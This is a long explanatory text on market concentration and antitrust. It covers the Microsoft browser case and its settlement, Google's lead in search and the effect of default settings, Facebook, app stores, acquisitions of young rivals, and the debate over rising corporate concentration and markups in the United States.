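This is good evidence that an early lead in software is not enough to stay ahead, but weaker evidence about operating systems. Excel could open Lotus files, so people who switched kept their work, and the move from MS-DOS to Windows made many of them choose new programs anyway. In terms of the example, b was small or compatibility was high. A new operating system needs thousands of developers as well as users. A few developers may write for it early to have a category to themselves, but the District Court found that paying enough of the others to write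 for it would cost far more than a new system could expect to earn.

### Netscape and Java

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and it soon became by far the most widely used browser. Navigator had its own APIs and ran on more than fifteen operating systems, so a program that relied only on those APIs would run on all those systems. Java, a set of programming tools that Sun Microsystems announced in May 1995, was also meant to let programs run on many operating systems, and Netscape agreed to distribute it with Navigator. If enough programs came to depend on software of this kind, called middleware, users could choose an operating system on quality and price alone.

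Navigator and Java were still far from able to replace Windows as a platform for software. Together they had fewer than 1,000 APIs, while Windows 98 had nearly 10,000. But Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief executive, saw the danger early and described it to his executives in a May 1995 memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave". Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, that July. It gave the browser away and tried to keep Navigator's usage too low for developers to bother writing software for it.

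An earlier case about Microsoft's licence terms had ended in a consent decree. In May 1998 the Department of Justice and a group of states sued again, and the District Court ruled against Microsoft on most counts. Microsoft appealed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) judged its actions one by one:

| What Microsoft did | Ruling on appeal |
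|---|---|
| Stopped PC makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon or promoting rival browsers at start-up | Illegal |
| Stopped PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop with another screen | Legal |
| Mixed browser code with Windows code and took away the option to uninstall the browser | Illegal |
| Overrode the user's choice of browser in certain cases | Not liable, because the plaintiffs did not rebut its technical reasons |
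| Gave Internet Explorer away and paid internet providers for customers who used it | Legal |
| Made exclusive deals with internet providers | Illegal |
| Wrote a faster version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's | Legal |
| Misled developers into writing Java programs that ran only on Windows | Illegal |
| Threatened Intel to make it stop helping Sun | Illegal |

So Microsoft was allowed to offer a better or cheaper product, even at a loss, but not to block its rivals' best ways of reaching users unless it could show some benefit from doing so. The two most effective ways to distribute a browser were through PC makers, which could install it before sale, and internet providers, which could include it with their software. Microsoft had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest providers in North America. One of them, America Online (AOL), agreed to supply no more than 15 percent of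 its subscribers with another browser. Netscape could still distribute its browser through downloads, which were slow at the time, and on disks sent by post.

Microsoft put cruder pressure on Apple. Apple's business was in steep decline in 1997, and 90 percent of Macintosh users with a suite of office programs used Microsoft's. Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Office for the Macintosh. Within a month Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser, and Microsoft had promised to keep updating Office for at least five years. The appeals court held that this deal was illegal too.

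Microsoft (1999) responded to the trial court's findings by saying that consumers choose the best products and that the court had failed to reflect the "phenomenal competition" in software. There was some truth in this, since the court itself found that Internet Explorer had benefited consumers by pushing Netscape to improve Navigator and helping to force it to stop charging for the browser.

On appeal, Microsoft also argued that software leaders hold their position only until the next innovation displaces them. The judges did not rule this out, but they held that only substitutes likely to arrive fairly soon can restrain a firm's prices, however fast the industry changes in the long run.

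### From breakup to settlement

In June 2000 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with Office, Internet Explorer and everything else. An independent owner of Office would have had good reason to sell it for any operating system with enough users, which would have weakened the applications barrier.

The appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems, but threw out the breakup. Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, although Microsoft had offered 23 witnesses, and he had explained the order in four paragraphs. He had also given secret interviews to reporters during the case, so the appeals court sent the case to a different judge. It also reversed Jackson's finding that Microsoft had attempted to monopolise browsers, and told the lower court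 to reconsider, under a different standard, whether tying the browser to Windows was illegal.

The judges' deeper doubt about the breakup was whether Microsoft's illegal conduct had caused its dominance. Jackson had found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. The Court of Appeals considered it enough for liability that both were plausible threats and that crushing such threats can help preserve a monopoly. A stricter rule would reward monopolists for acting against rivals before they had proved themselves. But a breakup required clearer evidence of causation, and the government faced the same problem when it later sought to break up Google and Meta.

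In September 2001 the Department of Justice dropped its tying claim and its request for a breakup, which left Windows and Office in the same company, and it soon reached a settlement with Microsoft. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), Microsoft could not stop PC makers from installing rival software or retaliate against them for promoting it. Microsoft also had to offer large PC makers uniform licence terms, give up most exclusive deals and disclose the APIs that its own middleware used.

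Massachusetts wanted tougher terms and lost its appeal in 2004, in an opinion by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg. Microsoft was slow to comply, taking years to produce usable documentation of the protocols that let other companies' software work with Windows, and the court extended parts of the judgment. The judgment expired in May 2011, as Redmond Channel Partner reported in *Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft* (2011).

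### Did the case make room for Google?

The settlement came too late for Netscape. AOL had agreed to buy the company in November 1998, and by 2002 Internet Explorer accounted for over 90 percent of browser use. Debate about the case since then has mostly been about Google, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded in September 1998, four months after the government sued Microsoft.

Those who credit the antitrust case with protecting Google point out that most of Google's early users reached it through Microsoft's browser on Microsoft's operating system. Microsoft could have steered them elsewhere or made Google work badly, and it had done comparable things to Navigator. With the lawsuit under way, it would have had to do so under a judge's scrutiny. At a conference in 2019, Gates said that without the case Microsoft would have been more focused on phones, and people would now be using its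 software instead of Google's Android. His account supports the idea that the case weakened Microsoft, but he also had an interest in blaming the case for a very expensive mistake.

Google used the settlement directly at least once. In 2007 it complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own tool for searching files on a PC, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose a different default. But Google was the leading search engine by then.

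The case for the web begins with the fact that a search engine runs on its owner's servers and appears in any browser. Google did not need developers to adapt their programs to it, and users gave up nothing by trying it, so the applications barrier did not protect Microsoft in search. The District Court had already said that computing on remote servers might one day displace the PC operating system. The settlement covered browsers, media players and similar software on the PC, and took effect when Google was already popular. Microsoft was also slow for ordinary reasons, and relied on other companies' search technology until it launched its own in 2005. It later made its own search engine the default in its browser, but most people still went to Google, even after the judgment had expired.

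No comparison can settle how much the antitrust case helped Google, because there was no similar company that avoided a lawsuit. The web probably deserves most of the credit for Google's success, because Google needed it whether or not the government sued. The case gave Google some protection by making it risky for Microsoft to use its browser against websites in the few years when that might have worked. Showing that Google would have failed without the case would require evidence that Microsoft would otherwise have blocked it and held back for legal reasons, which Gates's remark about phones does not provide.

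### How long Microsoft's position lasted

Windows still runs most desktop and laptop computers in 2026, after the shift from typed commands to graphical screens and the arrival of the web. But it has lost the lead in personal computing as a whole, because far more people now use phones that run Google's or Apple's software. As with IBM and the mainframe, how durable its dominance looks depends on how far the new device substitutes for the old one.

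On phones, the applications barrier worked against Microsoft. Its huge stock of software was written for a mouse and an Intel-compatible processor and was little use on a small touchscreen. Developers were already writing for the iPhone and Android, and few wanted to adapt their work for a third system with hardly any users. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and took a $7.6 billion write-down on it the following year.

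Microsoft, founded in 1975, has nevertheless lasted, and in 2026 it is still among the most valuable companies in the world. Windows and Office kept earning money while it fell behind in search and phones, which gave it time to find another business. It used its ties with corporate customers to build a large cloud business, renting out computing power over the internet, and it later acquired a stake in OpenAI. IBM survived the loss of its lead in a similar way, but Microsoft did better, becoming the most valuable company in the world again in 2018.

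Gates's fortune has lasted longer than his control of Microsoft. He stepped down as chief executive in 2000 and left the board in 2020. He has sold or given away most of his Microsoft shares but is still one of the richest people in the United States.

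## Search, social networks and smartphones, 1998 to 2019

Google entered a crowded market in 1998. Yahoo had started in 1994 as a hand-compiled directory of websites, and Digital Equipment Corporation, the minicomputer maker, had launched the search engine AltaVista in December 1995. Lycos, Excite and Infoseek competed for the same users. Google passed them all in the early 2000s, and no search engine has overtaken it since. Social networks, smartphones and online marketplaces also had early leaders that fell behind before one or two firms took a lasting lead.

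| Market | Early leaders | Change of leader | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yahoo and AltaVista | Google, early 2000s | Google had 80 percent of US queries in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020 |
| Social networks | Friendster in 2003, then MySpace | Facebook, in 2008 worldwide and 2009 in the US | Facebook had over 3 billion monthly users by 2023 |
| Smartphones | Nokia worldwide, BlackBerry in the US | Google's Android and Apple's iPhone, 2010 to 2011 | The two systems ran over 99 percent of new smartphones by the end of 2016 |
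| Online marketplaces | eBay | Amazon, during the 2010s | In 2018 independent sellers sold $160 billion of goods on Amazon, while eBay's total was $95 billion |

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, model this sequence of heavy entry, shakeout and concentration. Small firms put up with losses for the chance of a breakthrough that would let them operate on a large scale. The first firm enters if

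profit while small + λ × (profit once large ÷ r) > 0

where λ is the chance of a breakthrough per year and r is the discount rate. Suppose a start-up loses $10 million a year, has a 5 percent chance each year of reaching a position worth $50 million a year, and discounts the future at 10 percent. The sum is −10 + 0.05 × 500 = 15, so it enters. As rivals make breakthroughs of their own, the prize shrinks. At $15 million a year the sum is −2.5, and the firms that are still small begin to leave.

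A market can therefore become concentrated without any firm behaving unfairly. But Beraja and Buera consider only cases in which large firms never leave the market, so their model cannot show how long the winners last, which depends on what protects them.

### User data and search

Google's first advantage was its method of ranking a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were, which did not depend on having many users. Once many people were using Google, it also learned from their clicks which results were useful and improved its rankings accordingly. More users could thus lead to better results, which would attract more users. In an August 2024 opinion in the government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined.

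The extra data may be worth less than this gap suggests. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how its results for new queries improve as it collects more data. They measured quality by the click-through rate, which reflects how often users click on a result. This rate rises with the logarithm of the number of queries, so going from 1,000 queries to 2,000 helps as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. They predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

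This estimate rests on strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues call it more speculative than their other findings. It also leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches. But a field experiment gave them another reason to doubt that data explains Google's lead. They reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some users. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points.

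Google's internal experiments suggested that it could make its results much worse without losing much revenue, which suggests that it has market power. If users respond so little to quality, a rival with better data will not win many of them.

### Network effects and Facebook

MySpace was the largest social network in 2005, when News Corporation bought its parent company for $580 million. Facebook passed it within four years, even though network effects ought to make the largest network the safest. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

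MySpace's size protected it less than it seemed to, because students care whether their friends are on a network, not how many strangers are. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, and more than half the undergraduates joined within a month. It then spread from one university to the next and opened to the general public only in September 2006. In the tipping model, a newcomer with 1 percent of the country's users can have 60 percent of the users on one campus, which may be enough to bring in the rest of the campus. Joining Facebook was also easy because students could keep their MySpace pages.

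Once Facebook had signed up most groups of friends, the same network effect helped it. Google launched a rival network, Google+, in June 2011 and promoted it across its other services. It closed the consumer version in 2019, after disclosing that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds. Google had plenty of money, good engineers and hundreds of millions of account holders, but few groups of friends had a reason to move together. Google+ may also have been a dull product, but its failure is better evidence of a network effect than Facebook's size is.

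### App stores and Amazon's marketplace

Apple's App Store, which opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps, was a two-sided market. It served users and developers, and each group benefited when the other grew. Apple normally kept 30 percent of each sale. Apps attracted users and users attracted developers, as had happened with Windows. BlackBerry released a new operating system in January 2013 with 70,000 apps, about as many as Windows had in the late 1990s. Apple had more than 700,000 by then, and BlackBerry's system failed.

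Two smartphone operating systems survived because developers could afford to write a popular app twice, but rarely again for a third system. Apple's and Google's systems both had the apps that most people wanted. Google let manufacturers use Android for free, which put it on cheap phones that Apple did not try to compete with.

The owner of a platform can also compete with the businesses that depend on it. *Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020) cites a study by Wen and Zhu of Android developers who faced a growing threat that Google would enter their part of the market. The developers innovated less on the threatened apps, raised the prices of those apps and moved their efforts elsewhere.

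On Amazon the two groups are shoppers and independent sellers. Independent sellers' share of the goods sold there rose from 3 percent in 1999, when eBay was far larger, to 58 percent in 2018. eBay's lead did not protect it, partly because sellers could list their goods on both sites. Amazon also offered fast delivery, and from 2006 independent sellers could store goods in its warehouses. Economies of scale in delivery probably mattered at least as much to Amazon's rise as the tendency of buyers and sellers to attract each other.

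### Default settings

Most browsers and phones come with a search engine already selected. Mehta found that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be this default, and that Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google also paid companies such as Samsung and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Google had nearly 90 percent of US queries and almost 95 percent of those on mobile devices. Bing had about 6 percent overall, but about 80 percent on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default.

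The Edge figure may exaggerate the power of defaults, because people who prefer Google may be more likely to install Google's Chrome browser instead. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults who used desktop or laptop computers. A browser extension recorded the participants' searches for two months, and 1,461 people met all the criteria and stayed to the end. Before the experiment, 96 percent of participants used Google for most of their searches. These were the main groups of Google users:

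| Group | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Learned how to change their bookmarks | No change |
| Active choice | Had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it | 1.2 percent switched to Bing |
| Default change | Could earn $10 by using Bing for two days and got no reminder to switch back | 81 percent accepted, and 46 percent of those were still using Bing after two months |
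| Switch bonus | Could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, then had to choose a default | Of those who switched for $10, 33 percent chose to keep Bing |

Hardly anyone picked Bing when simply asked to choose a search engine, so the effort of changing a setting cannot be what keeps most people on Google. Yet a third of those who were paid $10 to try Bing wanted to keep it. In an exit survey, 66 percent of those who had actively chosen to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected. Inertia also mattered, as 42 percent of those who stayed with Bing in the default change group said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to do so.

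Many users had only a weak preference against Bing. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent during the two weeks, although $25 raised it only to 74 percent.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose. The cost of switching turned out to be negligible, which leaves a simple relationship for people whose default is Google:

Bing's share = fraction who ever consider the choice × fraction of those who think Bing is better

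They estimate that 34 percent of users never consider the choice. Suppose that 5 percent of Chrome users think Bing is better. Bing's share is then 0.66 × 5 = 3.3 percent, and a screen that makes everyone choose would raise it only to 5 percent. If people had tried Bing and 20 percent preferred it, its share would be 0.66 × 20 = 13.2 percent even without a choice screen. On this account, Google's default position works mainly by keeping people from finding out whether they like the alternative.

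The full model gives these predictions for a desktop market that consists of Google and Bing, with Bing starting at 11 percent:

| Change | Effect on Bing's share | Effect on consumers, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen in Chrome | Up 1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default in every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Bing as the default, with a choice screen some time later | Up 15 points | Almost none |
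| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | Up 13 points | Gain of $6 |

Removing all the frictions would more than double Bing's share, but Google would keep 76 percent. The HHI in this two-firm market would fall from 8,042 to 6,352, still far above the level regulators call highly concentrated. Most of Google's desktop lead therefore seems to reflect what people prefer when they know both products.

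The result may not apply to phones, which account for much of Google's payment to Apple and on which changing a default could be harder. The participants were younger and better educated than the average American adult, and people who take surveys for money may respond more than others to a $10 offer. A two-month experiment also could not show whether Apple would have built its own search engine if Google had not been paying it. Microsoft supplied the search logs and had employed three of the five researchers, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

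### Buying young rivals

The move from desktop computers to phones could have weakened both Google and Facebook, and both used acquisitions to adapt. Google bought Android, then a small start-up, in 2005. Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees and no revenue, for $1 billion in 2012. In 2014 it agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp.

Both apps were growing quickly on phones and might have become full rivals to Facebook. Instagram had about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it and more than a billion by 2018. This growth could mean that Facebook removed a serious threat, but it could also mean that Facebook's money and engineers made Instagram a success.

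These were a tiny fraction of the purchases by large technology firms. The FTC examined 616 other acquisitions by Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft from 2010 to 2019. It counted only deals worth at least $1 million that the companies did not have to report to the antitrust agencies, so Instagram and WhatsApp are not included. About 65 percent of the deals were worth between $1 million and $25 million, and at least 39 percent of the targets whose age was known were less than five years old.

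More than 75 percent of the deals included non-compete clauses for founders and key employees. California allows such clauses when owners sell a business, so these purchases could prevent people from leaving to start competing firms, as Fairchild's engineers had done.

A large firm may even buy a young one to shut it down. Suppose an older company expects to earn $100 million from a drug, and a start-up needs another $20 million to finish a competing one. If the start-up succeeds, each firm will earn $40 million before that cost, so the start-up would make a profit of $20 million and the older company would earn $60 million less than it expected. If the older company owned both drugs, they might earn $110 million together. Finishing the new drug would then cost $20 million and bring in only $10 million more. The older company would therefore gain by buying the start-up for anything less than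 $60 million and abandoning the new drug.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) used data on more than 16,000 drug projects to test whether companies buy competitors to shut down their projects. Acquired projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development if they overlapped with the buyer's own drugs or projects. This was also true of start-ups with a single drug, so buyers were not simply keeping the best of several projects. The paper estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions. Deals involving overlapping projects also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the FTC.

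These percentages apply to pharmaceuticals, where researchers can follow a project through clinical trials whoever owns it. They are not estimates for software. Facebook kept both Instagram and WhatsApp running, so neither was a killer acquisition in this sense.

Acquisitions could also discourage start-ups that nobody has tried to buy. Zingales and colleagues consider app designers who must adapt their work to a new platform. If they expect Google or Facebook to buy the platform and absorb its best features, they can wait instead of adapting. The new platform then attracts fewer apps and users, so it sells for less, and investors have less reason to fund the next one. Founders would benefit from a credible promise not to sell, and Zingales and colleagues suggest that giving founders shares with extra votes may partly serve this purpose. Facebook's co-founder Mark Zuckerberg, who had firm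 control of the company, turned down a $1 billion offer from Yahoo in 2006.

The usual reply is that a sale to a large firm rewards founders and their investors, as Bauer and Prado describe in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*. Suppose a start-up costs $25 million to build and has a 2 percent chance of becoming an independent company worth $1 billion and a 10 percent chance of selling for $100 million. It is worth $30 million to investors if the law allows the sale, but only $20 million, less than it costs to build, if the law forbids it. The argument fails if the prospect of a sale damages the start-up's chances of succeeding alone enough. If that prospect halves both the chance of independence and the sale price, the start-up is worth $15 million, less than the $20 million it would be worth under a ban.

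Evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed:

- Zingales and colleagues found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell by over 40 percent, relative to software as a whole, in the three years after a purchase by Google or Facebook. It rose after purchases by other companies, according to Chicago Booth, but the analysis covered only nine Google and Facebook purchases.
- Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, used data on more than 700 product categories from 2003 to 2021. After purchases by large technology firms, fewer companies entered the same categories and venture funding fell, in both the United States and Europe.
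- Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, also found less venture investment, but the effects on patenting varied by buyer and period, and both outcomes improved over time.
- *Effects of big tech acquisitions on start up funding and innovation* (2021), an analysis by Prado and Bauer of more than 32,000 venture deals, found that funding rose after purchases, although the effect did not last.

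A fall in funding can also have an innocent cause. Koski and colleagues note that investors may have backed several similar start-ups in the hope of selling one to a large firm, and lost interest once that firm had bought one. Overall, the research gives some reason to worry about purchases by the largest platforms, but does not establish that they usually reduce innovation. Averages across hundreds of small deals are a poor guide to the few that may have mattered most, such as the purchase of Instagram.

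### TikTok and AI answers

The Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok outside China in 2017. The next year it merged TikTok with Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app it had bought that was popular with American teenagers. By September 2021 TikTok had a billion monthly users. It chooses videos by strangers based on what each person has watched before, so new users don't need friends on the app. This let TikTok avoid the network effect that had held back Google+. But entry was still expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok spent close to $1 billion on advertising in 2018.

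In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of American adults, 71 percent said they used Facebook, 50 percent Instagram and 37 percent TikTok. Among teenagers in 2024, 63 percent used TikTok and 61 percent used Instagram, while Facebook use had fallen to 32 percent from 71 percent a decade earlier. Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, added short videos to its own apps, and its revenue grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $164 billion in 2024. Facebook still leads in connecting friends and relatives, but TikTok is a large rival for the time people spend watching videos. As with IBM and Microsoft, how durable Meta's lead is depends on which of these counts as the market.

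Google's lead in search survived the move to phones. The web-traffic firm StatCounter still put its worldwide share at about 90 percent in 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But that figure leaves out questions that people ask a chatbot instead, because StatCounter compares the visits that search engines send to other websites. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. An Apple executive testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had recently fallen for the first time, although Google replied that its total queries were still growing.

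Google began adding AI-written answers to its American results pages in May 2024, and its search advertising revenue rose from $175 billion in 2023 to $198 billion in 2024. So far AI seems to have created a large alternative to search without shrinking Google's search business. ChatGPT gained its users without being the default search engine in any major browser, which suggests that defaults hinder a visibly different product less than a close substitute such as Bing.

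## What the national data show, and how economists dispute them

Tax records are a better guide to whether the American economy as a whole has become more concentrated than the markets for operating systems, search engines and smartphones. Those markets are famous because companies came to dominate them, so they can't show what happened across the whole economy. The Internal Revenue Service has published tables of corporations by size since 1918, and Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitised a century of them for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) to estimate how much the largest corporations held.

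| Group and measure | Period | Share of the corporate total |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent, by assets | 1931–2018 | 70 to 97 percent |
| Top 0.1 percent, by assets | Early 1930s–2018 | 47 to 88 percent |
| Top 1 percent, by sales | 1959–2018 | 60 to 80 percent |
| Top 1 percent, by net income | 1918–1974 | 60 to 79 percent |

The top 1 percent of corporations grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. Adding many tiny corporations could therefore raise the top 1 percent's share even if no large firm grew. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1 percent against the top 10 percent, and by following a fixed number of firms, such as the 5,000 largest. Concentration rose on these measures too.

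The rise also began long before the computer industry existed. The 100 largest manufacturers held around 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s. Other sectors followed later:

| Top 1 percent's share of assets | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67 percent | 85 percent | 95 percent |
| Services | 46 percent | 57 percent | 87 percent |
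| Retail and wholesale | 49 percent | 54 percent | 86 percent |

Profits followed a different path. Net income as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, fell gradually until the 1980s and then rose slightly. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and the industries they use are much too broad to be antitrust markets.

### Technology and fixed costs

In an earlier version of the paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) looked for the cause. They found that concentration in an industry tended to rise with the share of its investment going to research and information technology, and with the number of breakthrough patents. Over periods of about twenty years, the industries that concentrated most also increased their output most, which would not be expected if their leading firms had mainly been restricting supply.

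Their explanation is that technology increasingly lets a firm spend more up front to spend less on each unit. Suppose the old way of making a product costs $1 million up front and $9 a unit, and the new way costs $10 million up front and $6 a unit. The new way is cheaper only for a firm that sells more than 3 million units, because it adds $9 million up front and saves $3 a unit. Large firms adopt it and expand, while small ones survive by selling something a little different. The timing fits in restaurants, where concentration began to rise around the 1960s, when the big chains appeared.

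The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, in its 2023 summary of the research, adds that concentration is higher where fixed operating costs are higher. Trade and antitrust enforcement explain the rise in concentration poorly. American trade did not expand in the first half of the century, when manufacturing was concentrating, and the later rise was strongest in services, which countries trade less. Concentration also did not move with the number of antitrust cases the Department of Justice filed or with the budget of its antitrust division.

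These are correlations, and a count of cases is a crude measure of enforcement because a single case can matter more than a hundred others, as the 1956 settlement with AT&T did. But any explanation that relies only on events since 1980 has to account for the previous sixty years.

### Two readings of the rise since the 1980s

The long trend does not rule out a change in its character. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, use a simple model in which firms enter a market until the last one only just covers its costs:

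number of firms = margin × total sales ÷ fixed cost per firm

The margin is the Lerner index, and the fixed cost includes a yearly return on the cost of entering the market. With total sales of $1,000 million, a margin of 20 percent and a fixed cost of $20 million per firm, the market holds ten firms. If price-comparison websites cut the margin to 10 percent, five firms remain and customers pay about 11 percent less. If patents or licensing rules double the fixed cost instead, five firms also remain, but customers gain nothing. The HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,000 in both cases.

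**Superstars.** Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, think that something closer to the first case happened. They used census data on 676 industries from 1982 to 2012 and found that the leading firms' share of sales rose in most of the private sector. They wanted to explain why workers were receiving a smaller share of national income. In their model, a firm's labour share is

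labour share = α ÷ markup

where α measures how much labour contributes to production. With α at 0.66, an ordinary firm with a markup of 1.1 pays 60 percent of its value added to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.5 pays 44 percent. If superstars grow from a quarter of the economy to half, the overall labour share falls from 56 to 52 percent and the average markup rises from 1.2 to 1.3, although no firm has changed its prices or its wages.

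The data fit the model of Autor and colleagues well. Most of the fall in the labour share came from sales moving between firms, and labour's share fell most in the industries that concentrated most, where productivity also grew faster. In the model, tougher competition lowers each firm's own markup, which tends to raise labour's share, so the share falls only if the gap between the best firms and the rest is wide enough. Autor and colleagues add that a concentrated industry need not have a lasting leader, because one dominant firm can quickly replace another.

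**Entrenchment.** Covarrubias and colleagues accept this account for the 1990s, when concentration went together with higher productivity. They argue that it fails after about 2000:

- In the 1980s, one of the four largest firms in an industry had a 35 percent chance of dropping out of the top four within five years. The chance rose to 40 percent at the height of the dot-com boom and then fell to about 25 percent.
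- Leading firms spent 59 percent of their operating profit on equipment, buildings and research from 1980 to 1995, but only 43 percent from 1996 to 2017. Among the smaller listed firms the figure fell less, from 60 to 52 percent.
- Before 2002, prices did not rise faster in industries that were becoming more concentrated. Afterwards, a 10 percent increase in the top four firms' share went with prices about 1.5 percent higher over five years.

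None of these findings is decisive alone. Low turnover could mean that economies of scale keep an efficient leader in place, though Covarrubias and colleagues found that returns to scale had barely changed. The price comparison holds productivity constant, so it leaves out any price cuts that came from large firms' higher productivity. The investment figures seem harder to reconcile with the superstar account, because a firm winning customers through better technology should be spending heavily on it.

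Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, dates the change to 1981 and blames free-market policy. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, he argues that contests over new technology produce one or two winning firms, which then protect themselves with patents, regular updates and purchases of rivals. He estimates that monopoly profits have reached about 25 percent of corporate income since then, compared with 31 percent from 1870 to 1914. But he counts only tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, as a firm's capital, so an ordinary return on money spent writing software counts as monopoly profit. This inflates the figure most for technology firms.

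Comparing America with Europe should help decide between the two readings, since Europe has similar technology but has enforced antitrust law more strictly. Autor and colleagues found similar trends in Europe and concluded that weak American enforcement was unlikely to be the main cause. Covarrubias and colleagues found that European concentration had been roughly stable and concluded the reverse. They also cite a study by economists at the OECD in which the average share of the top eight firms rose from 21.5 to 25.1 percent in Europe and from 30.3 to 38.4 percent in North America. On those figures, technology could explain why concentration rose in both regions, while something specific to America could explain why it rose faster there.

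Both readings can also apply to the same industry. Covarrubias and colleagues scored industries on each kind of concentration. Computer manufacturing scored highest on the efficient kind, while telecommunications, banking and airlines stood out for the entrenched kind. Information and data services scored high on both, which fits Google's lead in search, since that lead comes from both real user preference and default settings.

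### How much have markups risen?

A large rise in markups would seem to be evidence of entrenchment. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of listed American companies, weighted by sales, rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. The increase came from firms with already high markups, which raised them further and gained sales.

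They used the method that infers a markup from an input the firm can adjust freely:

markup = output elasticity × sales ÷ cost of goods sold

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of the input. "Cost of goods sold" is the accounting term for the direct costs of production, such as materials and factory wages. It leaves out selling, general and administrative expenses, which include advertising, management and much of what firms spend on research and software. Critics object that these expenses have grown while direct costs have shrunk. A firm with these accounts illustrates the problem:

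| Per $100 of sales | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of goods sold | $70 | $53 |
| Selling, general and administrative | $20 | $35 |
| Profit | $10 | $12 |
| Markup over cost of goods sold (elasticity 0.85) | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Markup over both kinds of cost (elasticity 0.95) | 1.06 | 1.08 |

James Traina, then at the University of Chicago, made this correction in 2018 and found only a modest rise. But his version probably overstates marginal cost, because most of the expenses it adds, such as an advertising campaign or a head office, are much the same whether the firm sells a little more or a little less.

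Covarrubias and colleagues tested whether the ratio of sales to cost of goods sold is a reliable guide to markups, although a large rise in markups would have helped their own case. In 2001 the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, which exposed some American industries to much more competition. Profits in those industries fell, as expected, but the ratio rose because firms shifted their spending towards research, advertising and other overheads. A markup estimate based on the ratio would therefore have wrongly suggested that competition had weakened. The ratio also rose in Europe and Japan, without the large increase in profits seen in the United States.

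De Loecker and his co-authors reply that markups rose by more than overhead costs did, and that the average profit rate went from 1 to 8 percent of sales. The formula that links markups to profits allows a rough check:

average cost ÷ marginal cost = markup × (1 − profit as a share of revenue)

This puts average cost at 1.20 times marginal cost in 1980 (1.21 × 0.99) and 1.48 times in 2016 (1.61 × 0.92). If the ratio had stayed at 1.20, the higher profit rate would have raised the markup only to about 1.30. On their own figures, roughly a quarter of the increase from 21 to 61 percent is extra profit. The rest reflects a larger share of costs that don't vary with output, which makes the economy more like the software business. The rise in profit is still large.

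### Narrower products and local jobs

Concentration in a broad industry may rise while buyers' choices improve. C. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang tested this in *Concentration in Product Markets* (2021). They used surveys of what American consumers bought from 1994 to 2019, grouped products that buyers treat as substitutes, and counted brands with the same owner as one seller. More than 40 percent of these markets were highly concentrated, but concentration had been falling since 1994. When they combined the products into broad sectors, concentration rose. They attribute this to efficient firms moving into each other's markets.

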